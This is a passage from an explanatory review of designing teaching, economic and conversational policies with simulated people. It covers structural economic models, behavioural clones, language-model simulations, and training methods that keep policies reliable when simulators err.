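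For their next experiment, they accounted for the time each problem takes and used the table to choose a policy. It gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills they had probably mastered. The student models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points over the baseline, and most predicted at least one point. They then tried it with 220 fourth and fifth graders. Average scores were 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the baseline. Children taught with the new policy improved slightly more from their first test to their last (1.55 points versus 1.32), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A trial of this size can't rule out a benefit near the lowest prediction.

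The researchers identified two likely reasons. The children differed from those in the earlier data, and the simulated gain was much smaller for students from one school district. More importantly, the models assumed that each problem would take as long as it had before. Children in the earlier data had usually practised on many other problems before reaching the quick ones, which may be why they finished them quickly. When the new policy put these problems first, children took much longer to finish them.

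Every model in the table made this assumption, so their agreement was not evidence for it. A small pilot with the new order would probably have revealed the slower times.

### When a fitted student model helps

These failures led the same three researchers to review, in 2019, every experiment they could find that compared a data-driven teaching policy with an alternative. They counted 41 experiments in 34 papers, going back to the 1960s. In 21, at least one optimized policy significantly outperformed every alternative. Another four found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and in one an alternative won. (These categories add up to 40, so the review's figures don't quite agree.)

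How well optimized policies worked depended heavily on what they were teaching. They won 11 of 14 experiments on learning pairs, such as foreign words and their translations. They also often did well at choosing between types of activity, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem. They had no clear wins in experiments on ordering topics that build on one another, as in the fractions tutor.

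The review's explanation is that psychologists understand some of these tasks much better than others. Memory research had shown that people forget words and that spacing out practice helps. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson built this into a model in which a German word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. His policy chose whichever word was most likely to become permanently learned next. Compared with students who got words in random order, students taught this way did 108% better, and students who chose their own words did 53% better. The two word-learning experiments that found no difference had both used a model that ignores forgetting. Such a model gives a tutor no reason to return to a word the student already knows.

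A direct comparison supports this. An optimized policy lost in only one experiment. It used Atkinson's model, fitted to data, and lost to a schedule based on a newer theory of memory, with settings chosen by hand. So a good theory with no fitting can beat a fitted model whose structure is less realistic.

Theory isn't the only possible reason for the pattern. Word lists are also simple, and the students usually start with no knowledge of the language. Many of the experiments took place in laboratories. Only three of the 15 in classrooms found a clear advantage for the optimized policy, and four more found one for some students. The successful experiments also tended to have weaker baselines. By the review's count, 71% of them tested the optimized policy only against random order or other policies that had never been shown to work well, compared with 35% of the experiments that found no significant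 effect. Some failures may also be missing because they went unpublished, as the second fractions experiment did until its authors included it in the review.

### Tutors deployed since 2025

A newer trial succeeded in a real course against a reasonable alternative. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a Python course that ran in ten Taipei high schools from January to June 2025. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot, which avoided giving away answers. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned half of the students to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

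The algorithm used a structured model of the student with three unknowns: starting ability, the highest level the student could reach, and learning speed. Chung and colleagues calibrated the model on a pilot study from the previous summer. As a student worked, the algorithm updated its estimates from the number of serious attempts at each problem and the quality of the conversation with the chatbot. A language model judged, for example, whether the student was trying to understand a concept or just asking for the answer. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and assigned its first problem. It repeated the process after the student finished that problem.

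On a written exam taken without AI, students with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants. The rest were excluded for reasons such as dropping out or cheating, and dropout rates were similar in the two groups. Chung and colleagues say the gain may equal six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

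The trial shows that the policy worked, but not whether it worked because its model correctly describes how ability grows with practice. According to The Hechinger Report, students with personalized problems also practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the others. Chung and colleagues' own analysis suggests that greater engagement produced the gain. Well-chosen problems may have kept students working, which would have helped the policy whether or not its model of learning predicted it.

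The result fits the 2019 review's advice to give the algorithm a narrow but meaningful choice. The fractions policy had chosen from 155 activities, while the Taipei algorithm picked only the difficulty level within modules that everyone took in the same order. All the Taipei students had volunteered for a course that could help their college applications. Those new to Python gained the most, while those with experience did about as well with the fixed series as with the algorithm.

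With enough students, a designer can sometimes do without a simulated student. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) describe an online tutor that decides what help to give after a wrong answer, such as which hint to show. They used data from one million students to assess 43,000 of these forms of help. Their method, a multi-armed bandit, tries the options on real students and increasingly favours those that work best. This method suits choices whose effects are soon visible. Trying every order of lessons in a five-month course would take far more students, so the Taipei algorithm had to use a model to narrow the search.

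## Do models of people's goals predict responses to new policies better than behavioural clones?

The Taipei trial showed that its tutor helped students, but not that its model of learning was right. A stricter test is to use a model to forecast what people will do under a policy missing from the data it was fitted to, then compare the forecast with what they do. Economists have done this several times with structural models, and many of the forecasts were good. Few studies have compared those forecasts with a pattern-fitting model's predictions for the same policy.

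### How structural estimation works

In an invented town, the bus has always cost 2 and the operator is considering a fare of 3. The bus is slower than driving. Half the commuters take the bus at workplaces where parking costs 4 a day, and 73% do at workplaces where it costs 6.

An economist starts by writing down what commuters want and what they can choose. Suppose they know the prices and travel times, dislike spending money and dislike the slower journey. The advantage of the bus over the car is then

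V = a × (parking charge − bus fare) − c

where a is how much a unit of money matters and c is the nuisance of the extra travel time. The model leaves out other influences, such as rain or a heavy bag, and treats them as random. If they follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then

P(bus) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

This is the logit formula, and the quantal response model of attackers has the same form.

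The next step is to find the values of a and c that make the recorded choices most probable. Here, a = 0.5 and c = 1 reproduce both groups' choices exactly. With parking at 4, V is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which gives 50%. With parking at 6, V is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, which gives 73%. The estimates also imply that people dislike the slower journey as much as paying an extra 2.

Finally, the economist changes the fare to 3 and recalculates the choices. Where parking costs 4, V falls to −0.5 and the bus's share to 38%. A behavioural clone fitted to the same records could learn the effect of parking charges, but it would have no examples of a different fare. The structural model can forecast the effect of a new fare because it is built on the assumption that money spent on fares matters as much as money spent on parking.

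It also assumes that a and c will stay the same at the new fare. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a survey of structural models and experiments, calls this structural invariance. This assumption would fail if commuters resented the fare rise, or if the operator responded to lost passengers by running fewer buses, which would increase c. The estimates could also be wrong from the start. If the workplaces with expensive parking happen to be near bus stops, the estimated sensitivity to price will include some of the effect of that convenience.

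A structural model of the shop's customers would also need to include their beliefs about next week's price, or it would mispredict their response to the permanent discount, as the clone did.

Todd and Wolpin point out that economists choose many of a model's formulas partly because they are easy to compute, and often revise a model until it fits. A good fit to the original data is therefore weak evidence for the model. They recommend estimating the model without one of the groups in an experiment, then predicting that group's behaviour. They trace this approach to a 1985 study by David Wise, who estimated a model of housing demand from families without a rent subsidy and used it to forecast the choices of families who received one.

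### A train that nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was building a new rail system, BART. Transport planners usually used gravity models, which predict the number of trips between two parts of a city from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models had no good way to represent a kind of transport the city didn't have yet.

The economist Daniel McFadden instead surveyed individual commuters and estimated how features such as waiting time affected their choices. He could then model the train as a new combination of costs and times. McFadden's team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. BART's own early forecast of total ridership that year was also too high, at 258,500 riders against an actual 131,400, according to Access Magazine (2016).

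McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and how many would keep taking the bus once BART opened. The logit formula may have contributed to the second error. With three options, it implies

P(bus) / P(car) = e^(U_bus − U_car)

where U is the value of each option to the commuter. The train doesn't appear in this ratio, so a new train must take passengers from buses and cars in proportion to their existing shares. If 80 of 100 commuters drive, 20 take the bus and the train attracts 10, the formula takes eight from cars and two from buses. In reality, a train may appeal mostly to people who already use public transport.

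These errors had little effect on the total, but they could have greatly affected decisions about the stations. A planner who used the model to decide how many parking spaces and connecting buses to provide would probably have chosen too few. A model can therefore forecast one policy's overall result accurately and still be unsafe to optimize against.

### Paying families to send children to school

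A Mexican experiment allowed a more detailed test. From 1998, the PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school at least 85% of the time. The average payment was about a quarter of family income. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a comparison group.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated their model without data from any family receiving the school subsidy. Every family in their data faced the same price for schooling, so they relied on differences in what children could earn by working. They published the final version as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).

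Their later survey explains the principle with a welfare benefit, and it works the same way for a school subsidy. Suppose a family earns 1,000 a month and its daughter could earn 300. If the subsidy is 200, the family has 1,200 when she attends school and 1,300 when she works. An unsubsidised family that earns 1,200 and whose daughter could earn 100 has the same choice. In general, with family income y, child wage w and subsidy b,

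income = (y + b) + (w − b) × (1 if the child works, 0 if not)

A researcher can therefore predict how subsidised families will respond by looking at unsubsidised families with higher incomes and lower child wages. This works only if both kinds of family care equally about schooling, apart from differences the researcher can measure. It also requires enough similar families in the data and a policy that can be rewritten in this way.

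In the full model, parents decided each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child would study, work or stay at home, taking later years into account. There were too many possible family histories to solve the model exactly, so Todd and Wolpin calculated the value of the future for 2,500 family situations and fitted a formula to approximate it for the rest. They also allowed for three types of family with different preferences.

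The table gives attendance in 1998 for children aged 12 to 15. Only the subsidised groups test the model on new data.

| Group | Predicted attendance | Actual attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls without the subsidy | 61.8% | 66.5% |
| Girls with the subsidy | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys without the subsidy | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Boys with the subsidy | 77.1% | 76.3% |

The model's predictions for subsidised children were within a percentage point of the actual attendance rates, but it predicted the change in attendance less accurately. It underestimated attendance without the subsidy, so it predicted an increase of 13.1 points for girls, when the actual difference was 7.9. For boys, it predicted an increase of 8.3 points, when the actual difference was 3.8. Todd and Wolpin instead subtracted girls' actual attendance without the subsidy from the model's prediction with it. This gave an effect of 10.1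 points, within the 7.9 to 10.3 range from their different analyses of the experiment. They also report that the model overestimated the effect on boys.

The experiment was too small to show precisely how large the model's error was. With about 200 girls in each group, the measured effect has a margin of error of about 9 points from chance alone. The model did worst with children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overestimated attendance in this small group by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

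The forecast depended on a peso of subsidy mattering as much as a peso of a child's wages. In a different model, fitted to subsidised and unsubsidised families together, the grant raised enrolment much more than an equivalent cut in child wages would. If that is right, Todd and Wolpin's model should have underestimated the subsidy's effect. It appears to have overestimated it, so another error may have more than offset this one.

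### Designing a better subsidy on the model

Todd and Wolpin also used the model to look for a better payment schedule. Most children finish fifth grade anyway, so they tested paying only for sixth grade and above. In the simulation, this cut the average cost per family from about 26,000 pesos to less than 16,000, but it also lost about 30% of the programme's gain in schooling for girls and a third of the gain for boys.

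This happened because payments for younger children helped families keep an older child in school instead of at work. In simulated families with one child, dropping the early payments did not change schooling. When Todd and Wolpin raised the remaining payments by 43% to bring the cost back to its original level, the gain in schooling was about 25% larger than under the original programme.

They did not test the new schedule on families, and the forecast leaves out effects on the wider economy. If many children leave work for school, employers may have to pay the remaining child workers more, which would make work more attractive again. In a simulation of the original subsidy with child wages 25% higher, girls kept 85% of their gain in schooling and boys kept 69%. As with the investment game's redistribution rules, people's reactions to one another can weaken a policy even if the model describes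 each family correctly.

### School choice and salespeople's pay

Before Boston changed which public schools families could apply to, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi recorded forecasts of how families would choose under the new plan. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* compares those forecasts with the choices families made. For one of the two grades studied, a simple rule of thumb predicted as well as the structural models.

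Much of the error came from wrong forecasts of who would apply, which the models took as an input. When Pathak and Shi used the actual applicants, the structural models did better than the rule of thumb, and refitting them to choices made under the new plan barely helped. This is good evidence that the estimated preferences were close to policy-invariant. A model can therefore describe people's choices well and still forecast poorly if the people who take part differ from those it assumed.

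In a 2011 article, Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used a structural model to choose a policy that a firm then adopted. They modelled how salespeople at a large US contact lens manufacturer adjusted their effort to quotas and bonuses. For example, a salesperson who is sure to miss this quarter's quota may do better to delay a sale until the next quarter. Misra and Nair recommended a pay plan without quotas. After the firm introduced it, salespeople changed their behaviour as the model predicted, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. The estimate compares sales before and after the new plan, so other changes in the market could account for some of the rise.

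These successes came from models whose goals and constraints matched the setting fairly well. Assuming that people pursue their own interests isn't enough. The redistribution rule trained on simulated "rational" players lost to one trained on behavioural clones.

### Pattern-fitting on the same experiment

Todd and Wolpin describe an early direct comparison by Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise. A firm's pension plan strongly encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982, the firm offered some workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted several models to data from before the offer and predicted how many workers would leave. A structural model that accounted for the value of working longer predicted the bonus's effect better than a standard statistical model.

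One result from the Mexican experiment seems to point the other way. Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, trained five machine-learning algorithms on unsubsidised families and predicted attendance among subsidised ones. The algorithms' predictions were off by an average of 2.15 to 2.54 percentage points across eight groups of children, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. The samples differed slightly because Chen dropped families with missing data and kept some that Todd and Wolpin had excluded.

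The table shows the errors, in percentage points, of the structural model and two of the algorithms for the older children. Positive numbers are overestimates. CART predicts with a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about a child, and a random forest averages the predictions of many such trees.

| Subsidised children | Structural model | CART | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
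| Girls aged 12–15 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Girls aged 12–15, behind in school | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind in school | 1.3 | −4.0 | −0.9 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind, finished primary school | 7.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Boys aged 13–15, behind, finished primary school | 8.4 | −5.7 | 0.0 |

The structural model was closer in most of the larger groups and did worse on average mainly because of the last two groups. The groups overlap, so those older children count several times.

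Chen concludes that the Lucas critique may not matter much for this kind of policy. The evidence is weak, because the comparison tests predictions of attendance levels, not of the change the subsidy caused. The subsidy could affect CART's predictions only through household income, which its tree didn't use, so CART would have predicted the same attendance if the programme had paid nothing.

CART still came close because it overestimated attendance even without a subsidy. Among girls aged 12 to 15 in the unsubsidised groups, its predictions were 4 to 7 points too high. Subsidised girls attended about 9 points more than unsubsidised girls that year, so the overestimate made up for part of the subsidy effect that CART missed. The tree predicted the same attendance for every subsidy amount, so a designer who used it to choose the amount would have chosen zero.

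A second algorithm, C4.5, didn't capture the subsidy's effect either. Even an algorithm that responds to income would miss part of the policy, because treating the subsidy as income ignores the condition that the child must attend school. That condition matters a great deal in Todd and Wolpin's simulations, where an unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year raised schooling by only about a fifth as much as the original programme and cost roughly ten times as much per family.

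Chen also simulated families from marriage onwards, without a subsidy. The structural model was off by no more than about 10 points, while some of the machine-learning models were off by 30 or more. Each simulated year depended on separate predictions of income, pregnancy and failing a grade, so mistakes could build up, as they do in a long conversation with a cloned user. Chen concludes that machine learning does better with plenty of data and that structural models are more sensible when data are limited.

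### When structure helps

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022), a larger comparison, helps explain why neither kind of model always wins. It used data from 44 groups of people who had taken part in experiments on risk. Participants were shown a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10, and gave the sure amount they considered equally good. The researchers compared economic models with two "black box" algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, which predict from similar past examples.

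When trained and tested on the same group of people, both algorithms beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though by small margins. The best economic model, a version of cumulative prospect theory, had an average error only 6% larger than the random forest's. In this theory, people can value gains and losses differently and give too much or too little weight to some probabilities.

The researchers then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the smallest error that any model achieved when fitted directly to the test group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did about equally well in easy cases, but the random forest did much worse in the hardest ones. The difference narrowed when they trained on three groups instead of one.

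Greater flexibility doesn't fully explain this difference. One international study asked people in 30 countries about almost exactly the same lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test with only those groups, all the methods had errors of about the same size. The economic models had an advantage only when the new groups faced different lotteries.

A simple example from the paper shows why. Suppose an economic model and a decision tree both learn from one answer, which is that people value a 50% chance of winning 10 at 3. The economic model uses this answer to estimate how cautious people are about risk, while the tree records the 3. If new people value the same lottery at 4, both models predict 3 and are equally wrong. But if a new lottery pays 20 with a probability of 10% and 10 otherwise, and people value it at 11, the economic model predicts just under 11 and the tree still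 predicts 3.

Modelling people's goals therefore helps with unfamiliar situations, which are one source of simulator error. It helps less when people respond differently to the same situation, as they do after adapting to a policy, unless the model also represents why they changed.

Andrews and colleagues note that their statistical guarantees don't automatically cover policy changes, because data from before and after a reform are unlikely to be interchangeable. To measure how well models usually forecast the effects of a reform, researchers would need many pairs of datasets from before and after similar reforms.

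### Language models as people with goals

Structural models take a lot of work, and each one covers a narrow set of choices. Families in Todd and Wolpin's model can't choose a different school, and commuters in McFadden's can't work from home. But a language model can respond to any situation a researcher can describe.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes using language models as economists use their imaginary rational person. A researcher gives the simulated person goals, information and resources in words, describes a situation, and observes the choice. In one simulation, an employer hires a dishwasher from applicants with different experience and wage demands. When a minimum wage is imposed, the simulated employers shift towards more experienced applicants. Real employers had also shifted towards higher-wage workers in an earlier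 field experiment.

Simulated people of this kind might be less exposed to the Lucas critique than an ordinary clone, because they can take account of a new rule. The shop's clone could not use the news that a discount was permanent. A language model could read the announcement, and may have learned from its training text that people don't stock up on things that will stay cheap. It would then change its behaviour for the right reason, without needing records of a permanent discount.

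But a language model that can read about a policy won't necessarily respond to it as people would. Models role-playing customers could read their instructions too, and were still more cooperative than real customers. Economists estimate the goals in a structural model from people's choices, whereas the goals in these simulations come partly from the researcher's instructions and partly from the language model used. When Horton and colleagues had models divide money without specifying a goal, some chose the largest total and others tended to choose selfishly. Models also differed widely in how strongly they favoured an option presented as the status quo.

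Simulated people can also be too alike. In another simulation, GPT-4 judged whether a shop was fair to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The researchers collected 100 answers for each combination of price rise and the simulated person's politics. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same. A policy optimized against such predictable simulated people could learn to rely on a reaction that only some real people have, as the customer-service agent trained with an almost deterministic user seems to have done.

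### Predicting or remembering?

The snow shovel question comes from a well-known 1986 study in which 82% of people called the price rise unfair. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the study, so a model may answer correctly by recalling the result rather than predicting it. Recall doesn't help with a policy that nobody has tried, so a correct answer here can make a simulator look more reliable than it is.

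Horton and colleagues tested whether the model was just repeating a remembered answer about snow shovels. They translated the question into ten languages and wrote ten new versions, such as a bakery raising its prices before a holiday. They also had GPT-4 write ten versions intended to produce different answers. The effect of political views on the simulated answers held up well enough to suggest that the model wasn't just repeating an answer. But these checks can't rule out that it remembered the general finding that people dislike shops taking advantage of sudden demand. The same doubt applies to the minimum wage simulation.

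Experiments with unpublished results are a better test. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict treatment effects in 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and just as high for studies that hadn't been published when the model was trained. This is strong evidence that language models can do more than recall results. However, most of the treatments were things like messages and short texts, and people answered immediately, so they had no time to learn as they would after a lasting change in prices or rules.

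In *General Social Agents* (2025), Manning and Horton used a language model to simulate players in invented games that nobody had played. They based the simulated players' instructions on theories of strategic behaviour, and used human data from a few related games to choose the mix of players. They then recruited people to play 1,500 games drawn at random from more than 880,000. On average, the simulated players predicted people's choices better than standard game theory, a model of limited strategic reasoning, or the same language model without the instructions.

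No published results existed for these games, so the model's success can't come directly from memory. The human data and the theories also mattered, since the uninstructed model did worse. The approach partly resembles structural estimation, because the researchers specified ways of reasoning, fitted the mix of players to recorded choices, and then changed the game. But the experiment measured only people's first attempts at each game, so it provides evidence about J(π,H0) but little about J(π,Hπ).

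### Centaur, a clone of laboratory behaviour

Centaur, by contrast, is an unusually broad behavioural clone with no separate account of people's goals. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who introduced it in *Nature* in 2025, trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict each person's next choice in 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The experiments included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

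Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story, added another option, or gave it a kind of reasoning problem missing from its training. These results suggest that a clone need not fail outside its training data. If that data is varied enough, a situation that is new in one respect may resemble familiar ones in others. The random forest in the lottery study likewise improved when it had more groups to learn from.

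Critics doubt that Centaur responds to the tasks themselves. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the original instructions with misleading ones, such as telling the model to always choose a particular option. Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, even though a person following the new ones would have chosen differently. This may be because the earlier choices in each transcript contain enough clues to predict the next one without understanding the task.

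A simulator's reliance on past behaviour matters more for policy design than for predicting an ordinary experiment. When a shop makes its discount permanent, the announcement may be the only sign of the change, and a simulator that relies on customers' past purchases would miss it. Centaur's high accuracy on new participants doesn't rule out this problem, because those participants had the same instructions as the people it learned from.

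## Which training and data-collection methods keep a policy reliable when the simulator is wrong?

Even good simulators make wrong predictions about policies that people haven't experienced. Designers can reduce the harm from these errors by changing how they collect data, how they train the policy, or how often they go back to real people. Many of these methods come from robotics, where the environment doesn't learn what to expect from the policy, so they address simulator error better than they address people adapting to the policy.

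### Letting chance choose some actions

Before fitting a simulator, a designer can make the records more informative by randomizing some of the old policy's actions. At the phone company, where the staff's choice of who got offers made the offers look harmful, a computer could make offers to a random half of some group of customers. The customers with and without offers would then be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a simulator fitted to that group would learn the effect of offers.

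Randomizing gives some people a worse action than the old policy would have chosen. Suppose the company has 10,000 customers and randomizes offers for 1,000 of them. About 71% of that group would stay, compared with 74% if the staff chose who got offers, so the company would lose about 30 more customers. But it could then measure the 12.5-point benefit of an offer with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If it went on to make everyone an offer, it would keep about 325 more customers than under the staff's choices.

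Random variation also fills gaps in coverage, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no choices have 32 combinations, while four styles of reply at each of ten turns have more than a million. Ross and Bagnell found that a designer who collects all the data before training often does best to cover every situation and action evenly, but that the guarantee on the policy's performance then weakens as the number of situations and actions grows. They also tried three ways of exploring in two hovering tasks with a simulated helicopter. In each task, a simulator fitted to a single batch of data led to a good controller with only one of the three.

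The most direct evidence about people comes from the food-delivery platform, where data from a randomized trial showed that the ordinary model was wrong about courier allowances. The Taobao search engine and the common-pool rule also came from simulators fitted to randomized records, and both worked with real people, but neither result shows how much the randomization contributed.

Randomizing brief actions does little to correct for behavioural response. Even if the shop chose its discount weeks at random, the clone would still predict 180 sales at a permanent price of 8, because customers in every recorded discount week expected the price to go back up. To learn how customers respond to a lasting price, the shop would have to randomize lasting prices, for example by announcing a permanent price of 8 in some towns and 10 in others, then waiting for customers to adjust. Google's advertising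 experiments did something similar with groups of users. Randomizing by town requires a much larger experiment, because each town provides only one observation, however many people shop there.

### Training on simulators that disagree

A policy that exploits a mistake in one simulator may do badly in another simulator without that mistake. Janner and colleagues used this idea for robot control. They fitted several neural networks to different random resamples of the same data, then picked one at random to predict each simulated step. To do well, a policy had to take actions that worked under most of the networks.

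A designer can also subtract a penalty from a policy's score when simulators disagree about it. Suppose five simulators score a cautious assistant at 69, 70, 70, 70 and 71, and an unusual one at 61, 64, 79, 82 and 84. The unusual assistant has the higher average, 74 against 70. If the designer subtracts the standard deviation of each assistant's five scores, the unusual assistant drops to about 64 and the cautious one to about 69. The penalty protects against lucky scores, but it also rejects unusual policies that really are better. Training several simulators also takes more computing than training one.

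The protection works only for errors that differ between simulators. If each simulator's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part, then averaging B simulators gives

variance of the error = (shared part)² + (individual part)² / B

where both parts are standard deviations. With a shared part of 6 points and an individual part of 8, the error has a standard deviation of 10 points for one simulator, 7.0 for five and 6.05 for a hundred. No number of simulators brings it below 6. The disagreement between them gives no sign of the shared part, because every simulator is wrong by the same amount.

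Simulators fitted to the same records share the flaws in those records. The phone company could fit a hundred clones to resamples of its data, and nearly all would predict that offers drive customers away. Simulators built on the same language model may share its politeness. The fractions tutor failed partly because all the student models left the time per problem unchanged. Simulators with different data and different assumptions, such as a clone and a structural model, are less likely to share an error, but they all lack behaviour that is missing from the records and that no designer thought of.

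Varying the simulated people in training has helped when the variety included things real people do. In Overcooked, an agent that practiced with 96 artificial partners of varying skill cooperated well with real players. In the WildChat experiment, Suh and colleagues gave their role-player random characters, but this added little. The assistant trained with the clone won 58.5% of its WildBench comparisons against the assistant trained with those characters.

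Bao and colleagues trained agents with some of the customer's sentences missing. The missing share was either fixed, rotated between none, 20% and 40%, or raised gradually. With 40% missing, their larger agent succeeded in 77.8% of booking tasks after the rotating version and 74.6% after training with complete replies, a difference within the spread between identical training runs. The smaller agent lost 9 to 11 points on complete replies after either rotating or gradual training. Adding variety can therefore make training harder without making the agent more robust, although the customers in these tests were all simulated.

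### Staying close to a familiar policy

A designer can also let the policy improve only as long as it stays near a familiar one, by choosing π to maximize

J(π,Ĥ) − β·KL(π‖π0)

Here π0 is a reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ. In a single situation it equals

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a) / π0(a)]

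where π(a) is the probability that π takes action a. Training averages this over situations. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that are rare under π0. If π0 never takes some action, the divergence is infinite for any policy that does, so the penalty forbids that action completely.

Suppose the reference assistant opens 10% of conversations with a clarifying question, and the simulator scores these openings 1 point higher than immediate answers. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective then asks with odds of (0.1/0.9) × e^(1/β). The table shows how the real score changes when the simulator is right and when questions actually lower the score by 1 point.

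| β | Conversations that open with a question | Change in real score if the simulator is right | Change if questions really hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 45% | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.25 | 86% | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | +0.90 | −0.90 |

A larger penalty weight β loses as much performance when the simulator is right as it preserves when the simulator is wrong. The penalty helps because simulators are usually more accurate about common actions, so the gains it gives up often exist only in the simulator. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for limiting how far a new policy diverges from the one that produced the data. They also point out that designers can control this distance directly, whereas the simulator's error is harder to reduce.

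Theory is little help in choosing β. The total variation distance between two policies is at most √(KL/2), which connects the penalty to the bound by Janner and colleagues. With an effective horizon of 20 turns and a simulator that is perfect on the old policy's data, guaranteeing an error of at most 2 points out of 20 would require a KL divergence of at most about three millionths in every situation, which is too small for any useful policy change. Designers therefore have to try several values of β and test the resulting policies on people or on a held-out simulator.

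The choice of π0 matters as much as β. In language-model training, π0 is usually the assistant before reinforcement learning. Staying close to π0 helps keep the writing fluent, but it keeps conversations similar to those the simulator learned from only if π0 behaves like the assistants in the records. In the WildChat experiment, the new assistant started from a much smaller model than those behind the recorded assistants.

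Taobao's live test of its penalty on large actions is the best evidence that a policy works better with real people when it stays close to past behavior. In Hanabi, experts did better when playing with an agent that stayed close to human play, though that agent had other advantages.

The penalty can reduce behavioural response a little, since a familiar policy gives people less to adapt to. But it measures only how unusual the actions are, so it can miss changes in what people expect. If the shop goes from offering a discount one week in ten to one week in five, the divergence is only 0.04 a week. Over a year, regular customers could still learn to wait for the next discount. Leeper and Zha similarly found that a small but lasting change can alter beliefs.

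### Short simulations that start from real situations

Janner and colleagues limited how long each simulation ran, but not how much the policy could change. Their algorithm picks a real situation from the records, lets the current policy act in the simulator for k steps, and stops. For a chatbot, each run would start partway through a real conversation. The simulator's errors can build up for only k steps, and the designer can generate as many runs as training needs.

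The tests of this method used simulated robots whose tasks last 1,000 steps. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened runs in the learned simulator from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced a worse policy, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps outside the learned simulator to match what a strong algorithm without one achieved in 3 million.

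The policy's simulated and real scores on Hopper were close, so it probably had not exploited the simulator. Short runs alone don't explain this, because the method also used several networks and kept collecting real data as the policy improved.

The main drawback of short simulated runs is that they miss later effects. If a clarifying question annoys a user by 1 point now but saves 4 points of frustration three turns later, a two-turn run counts only the annoyance. Janner and colleagues reduced this problem by adding an estimate of all later reward to each step. But their algorithm has to learn that estimate, which can be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as the simulator.

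Researchers disagree about what theory implies for the best length of simulated runs. In the bound by Janner and colleagues, one source of error shrinks as runs get longer, because the new policy has more time to reach the situations it would create. Another grows with run length and the simulator's error. Fan and Ramadge object that this bound would favour long runs in a nearly perfect simulator, although errors always accumulate. Their own analysis finds that shorter runs always give smaller error, but it doesn't measure the benefit that a short run leaves out. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of runs to estimates of where the simulator is reliable. These estimates help in situations with little data, but a clone fitted to confounded records can be wrong even where its estimated uncertainty is low.

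For conversations, the closest evidence is the WildChat assistant that practised single replies to real conversations and tied with the clone-trained assistant on WildBench. Short runs can't help with behavioural response, because habits that take weeks to form don't appear in a few simulated turns. Real starting points are also limited to situations that arose in conversations with the old policy. For example, if no assistant in the records asked five questions in a row, no practice run starts from that situation.

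### Returning to the real world for more data

Data from the new policy can fill that gap. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced a simple way to collect it, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They designed it for programs that imitate an expert, and tested it on tasks including a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track.

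A driving program trained only on a human's laps didn't improve with more laps, because they were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program drove, the human supplied the correct steering for each situation it reached, and the program was retrained on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, it never fell off the track.

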